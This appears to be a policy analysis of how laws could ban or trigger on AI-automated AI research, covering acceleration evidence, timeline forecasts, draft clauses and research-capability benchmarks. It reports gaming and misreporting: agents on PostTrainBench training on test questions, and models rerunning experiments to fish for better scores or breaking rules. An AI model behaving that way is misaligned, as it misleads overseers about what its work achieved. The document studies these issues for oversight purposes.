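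Davidson counts the events of 2026 against the most extreme form of the objection, that extra research labour barely helps without extra chips. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI, while its training compute grew no faster than before. This does not test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident that there would be none. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

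Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote, with others, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

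Assuming fixed compute makes the feedback easier to study, but the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better models earn money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop, and power or capital may run short. Still, a company that hit a compute bottleneck would slow only to the pace at which it could buy chips, which is not slow. Training time also slows progress, since each new generation can take months to train. Forethought again answers that better algorithms would shorten the runs.

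### Faster research without broader ability

General superiority might still be some way off even after an explosion in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities drive the feedback loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the broad abilities lagged, for instance for lack of data, as in the objection about deployment. They add that narrow progress might also eventually spill over into the broad abilities.

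The length of the delay depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a laboratory can check by running the larger version. The other is judging whether a higher score means that a model has become more useful, which is much harder to check. In the post's forecasting model, if AI improves at both skills equally fast, it surpasses top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of the speed of the first, the date moves back 20 months, to February 2029.

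For a ban that began with automated research, that delay would be useful lead time.

### How fast AI is improving now

The main evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's central estimate is that the pace has doubled, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up.

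Reasoning training could also explain the doubling. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and its ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, asked why coding agents should get credit for the later jump when nobody had credited them with the earlier one. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, on three of its four measures. The fourth used a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not been training their models for those conditions.

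Davidson replies to such doubts that faster progress needs some explanation. If AI did not supply much extra labour, and other inputs such as staff or compute for experiments had not grown unusually fast, then the same effort must have produced more than before. That would itself make an explosion more likely.

OpenAI supplied a second piece of evidence in November, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and a lower loss means better predictions. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty. A perplexity of four is equivalent to choosing between four equally likely options. All 13 models were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training.

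*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Nobody knows how much research a given fall in loss represents, so this does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times faster.

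More compute would also lower the loss, and OpenAI had unusually far to catch up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model it finished around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then trained successively larger models on chips it already had. That would produce the same bend in the line without any contribution from automated researchers. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If so, raw compute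 would explain less of the improvement, but human researchers could have found those efficiencies too.

The loss also doesn't fully measure what models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and noted that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. The sharp bend in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two broad indices of capability, one of which is the ECI. METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which the loss doesn't capture, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

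The accelerations at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore appear on different measures, and each has a credible explanation that does not involve automated research. METR's assessment is the stronger evidence because its staff saw inside the company. It makes it likely that AI really contributed, but does not show that the contribution will keep growing.

### Short and long forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has published some of the shortest timelines. Two of its milestones are useful for estimating lead time. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to the superintelligence that the bans describe.

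In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that the automated researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They started from METR's assessment, from which they derived a progress multiplier of 1.7. This means that AI is improving 1.7 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone. It is a bigger effect than an uplift of 1.7, in which staff get 1.7 times as much work done, because labour is only one of the things that research needs. Their methods give these dates:

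| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, fitted to a multiplier of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

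The first date is later if the model must also match a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026. Several of the methods start from the same assessment or from Anthropic's own data, so they are less independent than they look.

The individual forecasts give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass experts at everything before 2028. ronbodkin gives the group's median as July 2027, only five months after the full model's date for the automated researcher, though the two dates may rest on different settings. *AI 2027* allowed about a year between full automation of coding and superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the interval would be about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. So even these forecasters, who expect very fast progress, have described intervals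 ranging from a few months to a year and a half.

Their dates have also moved a good deal. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made few changes in August. At that point Kokotajlo gave the automated researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029, and his version of the model put the odds of a 1.7 multiplier by November at less than 4%. When METR's figure came out, the group concluded that the model had forecast progress that was too slow. The figure could also be too high, or AI may have caused less of the speed-up than METR thinks.

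Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reaches a similarly early date with a simpler argument. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This condition assumes that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, and the estimates of *r* and *σ* don't settle whether it is.

Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. He gave 2040 as his median for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He expects the gap of more than a decade because he, like Barnett, thinks progress will come mainly from more compute.

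Yet Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would yield AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median is far from the AI Futures dates, but legislators have to plan for the early cases as well as the middle one. If the fourth premise came true that early, Congress or Parliament would have at most about 25 months to pass a law, appoint inspectors and give them a way to tell that the trigger had been met.

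## Choosing what the law should name: an ability, an activity or a result

Before inspectors can look for anything, the drafter has to choose whether the rule names an ability (what a system can do), an activity (what a developer uses AI to do) or a result (how fast AI is improving). If a company has trained a system that can do most AI research but has not yet put it to work, an ability rule already applies. An activity rule applies from the day the company starts using the system to develop its next model. A result rule applies some months later, once progress has visibly sped up.

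### An ability

The best-known ability rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, attended the Beijing meeting in March 2024. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is autonomous replication and improvement. It rules out any system that is "able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly give their "approval and assistance". The red line also covers creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Without those words, a developer could argue that an AI that trains its successor has not improved itself.

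The words "able to" make this a rule about ability, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' announcement, describes it as a ban on developing systems that can improve autonomously. The words "and assistance" make the rule stricter, because a system that could do all the work itself once a person approved would still break it. The statement does not specify how much assistance is enough.

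It is also unclear whether "able" refers to skill or to access. A developer could have a system that has the skill to train a successor but deny it the chips and passwords it would need. If "able" refers to access, that system is unable to improve itself without approval, so it is legal. If thieves copied it to a computer without those restrictions, it would become illegal even though the system itself had not changed. A drafter worried about theft should therefore name the skill.

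To enforce an ability rule, an inspector has to show by testing that a system can do the work. The result depends partly on the tools the system is given. TrainExplorer's team of agents beat an ordinary coding tool running on the same model, so a clause has to specify which tools and how much compute the test allows. IDAIS would spare inspectors this work by requiring developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross a red line. But no number of failed tests can prove that a system lacks an ability, even though one success is enough to prove that it has one. Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed to the US House of Representatives a definition that includes AI that "may possess" the capability to cause widespread loss of human control. An inspector could quite easily show that a system "may" have this capability, perhaps for any frontier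 model.

The main advantage of an ability rule is that it applies earliest, before anyone has used the system for research. It also covers developers who never meant to use the system that way. But developers do not know in advance what a training run will produce. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, says in the podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that they may still be discovering a model's capabilities a year after testing it. If developing a system with the forbidden ability is a crime, a company could commit it before anyone there knew. A fairer law would require developers to test during training and stop when the ability appears.

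A rule that names an ability can also forbid far more than AI research. Much of that research is programming, and a model good enough to do it could also repair a hospital's booking software. The American precursor clause has this problem because it would ban possessing or deploying such a system for any purpose.

### An activity

An activity rule would let the hospital keep its model. The inspector would have to prove what a developer did, using computer logs, records of who or what wrote each piece of code, and interviews with staff. This is closer to ordinary regulatory work than predicting what a model could do. Compute records can help too. A California bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest laboratories devote to recursive self-improvement (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

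A rule that names an activity applies only once the activity starts. A company could lawfully build a system capable of automating all its research, keep it idle, and switch it on overnight. The law would then provide no lead time before the breach, and inspectors might need weeks to notice it.

ControlAI proposed an activity rule in 2024, two years before its British bill. *A Narrow Path*, its plan, includes a condition that no AIs improve AIs. Miotti argues that an AI able to improve itself or others could escape any other limit a government set. The rule covers only "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Miotti wants to stop GPT-4 from "considerably" helping to develop GPT-5. The rule would not cover an AI that transcribes a meeting about AI development or one that helps Nvidia design chips, and Miotti would leave borderline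 cases to the courts.

A commenter on the plan predicted that the condition would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI responded that the condition applies only to found systems, and the commenter replied that nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system. That is true, but the rule restricts only using found systems to improve other found systems, so most of ChatGPT's customers would notice nothing and AI companies would bear nearly all of the burden. The exemption for chip design is harder to defend, because faster chips let a developer train a stronger model in the same time.

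The Human Control Over AI Act, from Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that independently rewrite their central goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. Developers could resume such work once the federal government had safeguards in place and an agency had given its approval, reports Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Stan had not seen the bill and relied on CNBC's account of a summary from Khanna, so the final text may be more precise. The reported wording is very narrow. When a company uses one model to help train the next, no model literally improves *itself*. "Recursively" also suggests at least two rounds of improvement, in which case an inspector could not prove a violation until the improved model had helped to produce its own successor.

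Such wording concerns how an AI behaves. The World Economic Forum (2025) separates red lines on AI's autonomous behaviour, such as unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems, from red lines on people's harmful uses of AI. A company that orders its agents to build a better model is using AI, and the agents are doing as they are told. A law aimed at AI that acts without permission would miss this case, which is the most likely route to automated research.

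The data scientist Jeremy Howard opposes slowing AI down, but has suggested a simpler rule for those who want to. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he proposes that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should not use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else may. Howard argues that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. But a rival could use the top model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The rule would then restrict the rival instead of the previous leader.

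The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict the research itself, whether people or machines do it. Its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article VIII covers research into better methods of training general-purpose AI if they would "dramatically reduce" the computing power it needs or significantly raise its abilities "toward superintelligent performance". It also covers research into faster or more efficient AI chips, better ways to manufacture them, and methods of training a model across scattered sites that inspectors could not monitor. An international body would classify each kind of restricted research as either banned or controlled, and states would have to monitor controlled research. Research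 on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

An inspector applying Article VIII does not have to work out whether a person or an AI had an idea, which makes the job much easier. However, the article would also stop much human research outright, whereas a research trigger lets people continue until AI does a stated share of the work. The inspector also has to predict what research will lead to. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of how quickly one idea can advance AI. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper about machine translation, and an inspector that year might well have approved it as a specific application.

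The proposed checks on researchers are also designed for human researchers. Inspectors would interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If AI takes over the work, a handful of people could run a large research programme, and they might not know much about what it had found. Scher and colleagues warn that verifying that an existing AI is not doing forbidden research is much harder than verifying that nobody is training a new one. They wrote in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but it matters now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

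The need to prove intent is a further obstacle for a law that punishes a purpose. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by providing that anyone who carries out unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim" of creating superintelligence. This presumption would apply even to a company that said it was only fixing a commercial product.

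### A result

The third option is to name the pace of progress, however developers achieve it. This matches the fear behind a research trigger more closely than a count of AI-written code does, and some companies' safety thresholds use it. An inspector has to establish the old and new pace and, if the law is about automated research, show that automation caused the difference.

All three have been disputed at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the size of the acceleration depends on how it is measured and may have causes other than automation. A company could choose an expert witness to support whichever measure suited it.

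The rule would also apply late. Suppose it takes effect when average progress over the past 12 months reaches twice the old rate. If the pace triples overnight, the average takes six months to double, because only then has half the period been at the new pace. In that time the developer makes as much progress as it used to make in 18 months. Averaging over a shorter period would trigger the rule sooner, but a laboratory releases only a few major models a year, so one unusually good release could trigger it.

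A rule based on the pace of progress could also apply to innocent companies. A developer that had fallen behind could double its pace by adopting methods its rivals already used, as OpenAI may have done with pretraining. If the rule measured the pace of the whole industry, one laboratory's success would bring restrictions on all the others. A sudden acceleration is a good reason to send in inspectors, but on its own it is a weak basis for a ban.

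### Five ordinary practices

Any wording has to cope with what AI companies already do every day. Consider five practices:

- Code completion: a model suggests the next lines as an engineer types.
- Automated tuning: a program tries many training settings, such as how quickly a model adjusts to new examples, and keeps the best. Programmers were doing this long before language models existed.
- Model-written data: one model writes examples on which a developer trains another.
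- Model grading: one model scores another's answers, and the second learns from the scores.
- AlphaEvolve: Google DeepMind's agent for improving computer programs.

AlphaEvolve comes closest to recursive self-improvement. People give it a program and a way to score the program's performance. Google's Gemini models propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become examples for the next round. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up most of a training run. The new method made that piece of Gemini's low-level code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini thus helped speed up Gemini's training, although people chose the problem and decided to use the answer.

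The table shows how each wording applies to these practices when companies carry them out in the usual way, with staff in charge, to build a better general model.

| Wording | Code completion | Automated tuning | Model-written data | Model grading | AlphaEvolve's faster code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No AIs improving AIs", taken literally | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the tuner counts as AI | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
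| *A Narrow Path*, found systems only | Forbidden | Allowed, if people wrote the tuner | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The same rule, if the help must be considerable | Unclear | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Article VIII (Scher and colleagues) | Depends on the research | Depends on the research | Depends on the research | Depends on the research | Probably allowed |
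| Khanna's planned act, as Stan reports it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Beijing red line (IDAIS) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| ControlAI's British bill, with approval at each stage | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Taken literally, "no AIs improving AIs" would forbid everyday work at every AI company. The Beijing red line and the British bill, at the bottom of the table, would allow all of this work because people approve it and take part in it. The Beijing line could still prohibit a model used in the work if that model could have done everything alone. Much also depends on what "considerable" means. If a thousand improvements each cut training time by 1%, no single improvement is considerable, but together they eliminate almost all of the original training time.

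Article VIII applies regardless of the tool used. An engineer who developed a much better training method would break the rule whether they used code completion or typed every character. Generating data by a known recipe is probably not research, but inventing a much better recipe might be. AlphaEvolve's 1% reduction is hardly dramatic. But AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and that work could be banned under Article VIII, which covers chip design, but allowed under Miotti's version, which exempts it.

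The earlier treaty's definition of frontier methods includes generating data but leaves out prompting and anything else that does not change a trained model's parameters. TrainExplorer's gain came from organising its agents better, without retraining the model behind them, so the definition would not cover it. Scher and colleagues' later notes use a safer definition that includes improvements in how a trained model runs.

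None of these five practices is dangerous enough to ban by itself, and a law banning any one of them would quickly lose support. It makes more sense to count all five towards a total and to act when the total is large.

### Approval without understanding

Several drafts, including the Beijing line and the British bill, rely on human approval to keep automated research safe. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bipartisan American bill from 2026, would let federal evaluators ask companies how much work their AI completes "without human review", according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from one of its sponsors. Relying on human approval is popular because it appears to leave people in charge while letting useful work continue.

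The first problem is the number of changes to review. Suppose a laboratory's agents propose 2,000 changes a day and ten engineers spend their full eight-hour day reviewing them, which allows 2.4 minutes per change. If the agents become 8.5 times faster and the company hires nobody, each change gets about 17 seconds. The engineers can still click "approve" on all 17,000, and the company's records will show explicit human approval for every change. Anthropic already expects review to become a bottleneck, so companies will have a strong commercial reason to make it quicker.

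More reviewers would not help with changes that nobody understands. An engineer may see that a new training method raises a score without knowing why, or what else it has changed in the model. Some agents on PostTrainBench raised their scores by training on the test questions, and a reviewer who saw only the scores would have approved their work. The reviewer could ask another AI to explain the change, but the human check would then depend on an AI's explanation. A reviewer who has approved 500 good suggestions in a row is also unlikely to examine the next one closely, especially if a delay leaves expensive chips idle.

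A company can also approve experiments in bulk. A manager who signs a plan for 10,000 experiments has in some sense approved each one, even if the agents choose the details later. The British bill tries to prevent this by requiring approval before each "material" stage, but developers and prosecutors will disagree about which stages are material.

Careful approval would not solve the whole problem either. Even if the reviewers had plenty of time, understood every change and refused the bad ones, AI could do nearly everything else. Research could then run several times faster than before, and the company could reach superintelligence before legislators reacted. Human approval guards against an AI that pursues aims its developers did not choose, but it does much less to restrain a developer that knowingly chooses to go fast.

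Human approval is still worth requiring, because it creates a record, makes someone accountable for the decision and gives someone a chance to say no. Inspectors could test it by slipping faulty changes into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. But any legal measure of how much research AI is doing should count AI's work as AI's, even when a human has approved it.

### A sample clause

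An ability rule catches the idle system that an activity rule misses, and an activity rule catches a developer whose system did badly in tests but does most of the research in practice. A drafter can use both. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act does so for monitoring, since it would direct evaluators to test models' research ability and let them request figures on AI's actual work. A trigger could read:

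> (1) This Part applies to any person who trains or holds a frontier model, from the first day on which:
>
> (a) an AI system that the person possesses can do at least [A]% of frontier AI research with the tools and compute available to that person; or
>
> (b) AI systems do at least [B]% of the frontier AI research that the person conducts, commissions or hosts.
>
> (2) "Frontier AI research" means work that is intended or likely to increase the general capabilities of frontier models, or to reduce the compute needed to reach them. It includes work on training data, grading, software and chips.
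>
> (3) "AI system" means a system whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from instructions that people wrote.
>
> (4) Work that an AI system does counts as that system's work even if a person approves it.
>
> (5) If the person's models begin to improve markedly faster, the regulator may presume that paragraph (1)(b) applies, unless the person shows another cause.

"Trains or holds" covers the original developer and anyone who buys or steals a copy. It leaves out customers who only use a model over the internet, such as the hospital. "Able" covers the idle system, and "with the tools and compute available" prevents a company from testing its model in a poor set-up and running it in a better one. "From the first day" means the obligations start when the facts change, even if the regulator finds out later, so a developer has a reason to keep checking. The percentages are blank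 because they depend on how regulators measure research and how much lead time they want.

"Conducts, commissions or hosts" stops a company from avoiding the law by moving its automated research to a contractor or a subsidiary. Article VIII has a similar list, which includes funding, procuring and hosting. "Aims to increase, or is likely to increase" covers a developer that says it is only improving a product, and one whose modest project turns out to matter. "Likely" will cause disputes, so the regulator should give rulings in advance, as the body that classifies research under Article VIII would. The list in paragraph (2) counts model-written data, model grading and work like AlphaEvolve's towards the total, and the word "chips" closes the gap that Miotti left.

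Paragraph (3) borrows the idea of found systems, so that an old-fashioned tuning program does not count as AI. Under paragraph (4), if the engineer who has 17 seconds per change redesigns an experiment, that counts as human work, but a click does not. Paragraph (5) treats the pace of progress as evidence and requires the company to explain it, because the company has the records. OpenAI, for instance, could try to show that its loss fell faster because it had caught up on two years of delayed pretraining.

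## Testing whether a system can do AI research

Paragraph (1)(a) of the sample clause covers any system that can do a stated share of AI research, even if nobody has used it for research yet. To find out, an inspector has to give the system research to do. One task would not be enough, because research has at least five parts, and a system can be far better at some than at others:

- Reproducing results: rerunning a published experiment and getting the same answer.
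- Engineering: writing, running and repairing code.
- Optimising: improving something towards a fixed goal, such as making a program faster.
- Proposing experiments: deciding what to try next on a given problem, and what the results mean.
- Choosing directions: deciding which problems are worth working on at all.

A computer can score tests of reproduction, engineering and optimisation. Proposed experiments are harder to score, and researchers have barely begun to test how well systems choose research directions.

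### Reproducing results and engineering

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can take the files behind a published study, rerun the code and check whether the findings hold. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later, meaning they scored close to 100%. Scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, rose from low single digits to saturation in two years. A saturated test can still show that a system has the ability it measures, but not how far that ability extends beyond the test.

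METR's time horizon is less easy to saturate because it has no fixed top mark. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks and records their times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

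*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. If *β* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people in the comparison are new to the code, like a freelancer or a new employee, so an experienced engineer on the same project would need less time.

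| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The first four values come from Anthropic's summary of METR's results. The last is from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who also says the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

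METR has struggled to write tasks fast enough to keep up with the models. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. A month later, a progress report from METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, METR can't tell how long a task would have to be before the model started to fail. Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five hours to 66. From May, METR warned that any reading above 16 hours was unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

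Outside analysts have found that the trend is more robust than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But if METR's figures for how long tasks take humans were wrong by as much as one professional differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, a model measured at 40 hours might have a true horizon of 17 or 92 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so the regulator could declare the threshold crossed four months too early or too late. That error matters a good deal if the lead time is only a few months, as in the shortest forecasts.

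The same proportional increase in how long a task takes humans can also make it harder for an AI by different amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks barely get harder for AI as human time rises from two minutes to 30. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

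The more serious problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and usually an automatic check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of a week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' figures with an extrapolation from METR's chart and finds that, at an 80% success rate, they differ by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam used an extrapolation instead of direct measurements, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

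### Optimising towards a fixed goal

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) was METR's first direct comparison between agents and human experts at AI research. It consists of seven research-engineering problems, each with a working but poor starting solution, between one and six H100 chips (Nvidia's standard AI chip at the time), and a way to score improvements. People and agents worked under the same conditions, and which group did better depended on the time limit. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents of 2024 found quick improvements and then stalled, whereas people kept making progress.

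Anthropic's training-code test is a later example of the same kind. Claude achieved a 52-fold speed-up, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person. This is good evidence that Claude is superhuman at this task, though Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up in real training.

Agents do much worse when people have already removed most of the waste from the starting code. Programmers have competed for years to train a small language model, nanoGPT, as fast as possible. NanoGPT-Bench measures how much of several months of that progress agents can reproduce. According to the news aggregator Backlist, they recovered 9.3%, mostly by adjusting settings. A regulator should therefore ignore the raw speedup and compare agents with people who started from the same code.

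The scale of the test matters too. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* points out that Anthropic's internal evaluation runs on an ordinary processor and that OpenAI gave its agents a single Nvidia H100 chip for less than a day. Prime Intellect, which sells access to computing power, ran a nanoGPT contest 153 times with 18 models, giving its agents up to eight days and eight of the more powerful H200s. Even that is a tiny fraction of the compute a frontier laboratory uses for its own experiments.

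### Proposing experiments

In Anthropic's open-ended safety project, agents scored 97% against two researchers' 23%, and the agents had to think of the experiments as well as run them. They worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times the researchers' combined time. The comparison is still fair, because a developer can run thousands of agents. But the score measures what the agents can do as a group, and doesn't show whether each one has good judgement or the group simply tried more ideas.

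*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a model's research judgement separately from its coding. The model describes an experiment in words, a fixed coding agent writes the code and runs it on one H100, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. It has 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had them work through the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt became the standard.

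The score, called a multiplier, is the compute an expert needs to reach a result divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 chip-hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has grown more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout.

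Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having another model classify 540 of the models' submissions. It found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had no new components either, as 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% altered a known component. The tasks evidently did not reward invention, or did not allow time for it, so we can't use them to judge whether models are capable of it.

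The experts were clearly better at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. The models had a reliable score to guide them, which frontier researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall was not statistically significant, and no expert attempted the harder version, so experts might have done worse on it too.

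Models do much worse when the task is to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Owen and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI, tested whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could find a new technique for post-training. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a published technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but this fell to 15% once they allowed for slower training and removed improvements that broke the rules, and Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

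A November test by the company Synthetic Sciences supports the same conclusion. The agents had 12 hours with H100 GPUs for each of 25 research challenges and had to devise their own measures of success. All five models fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

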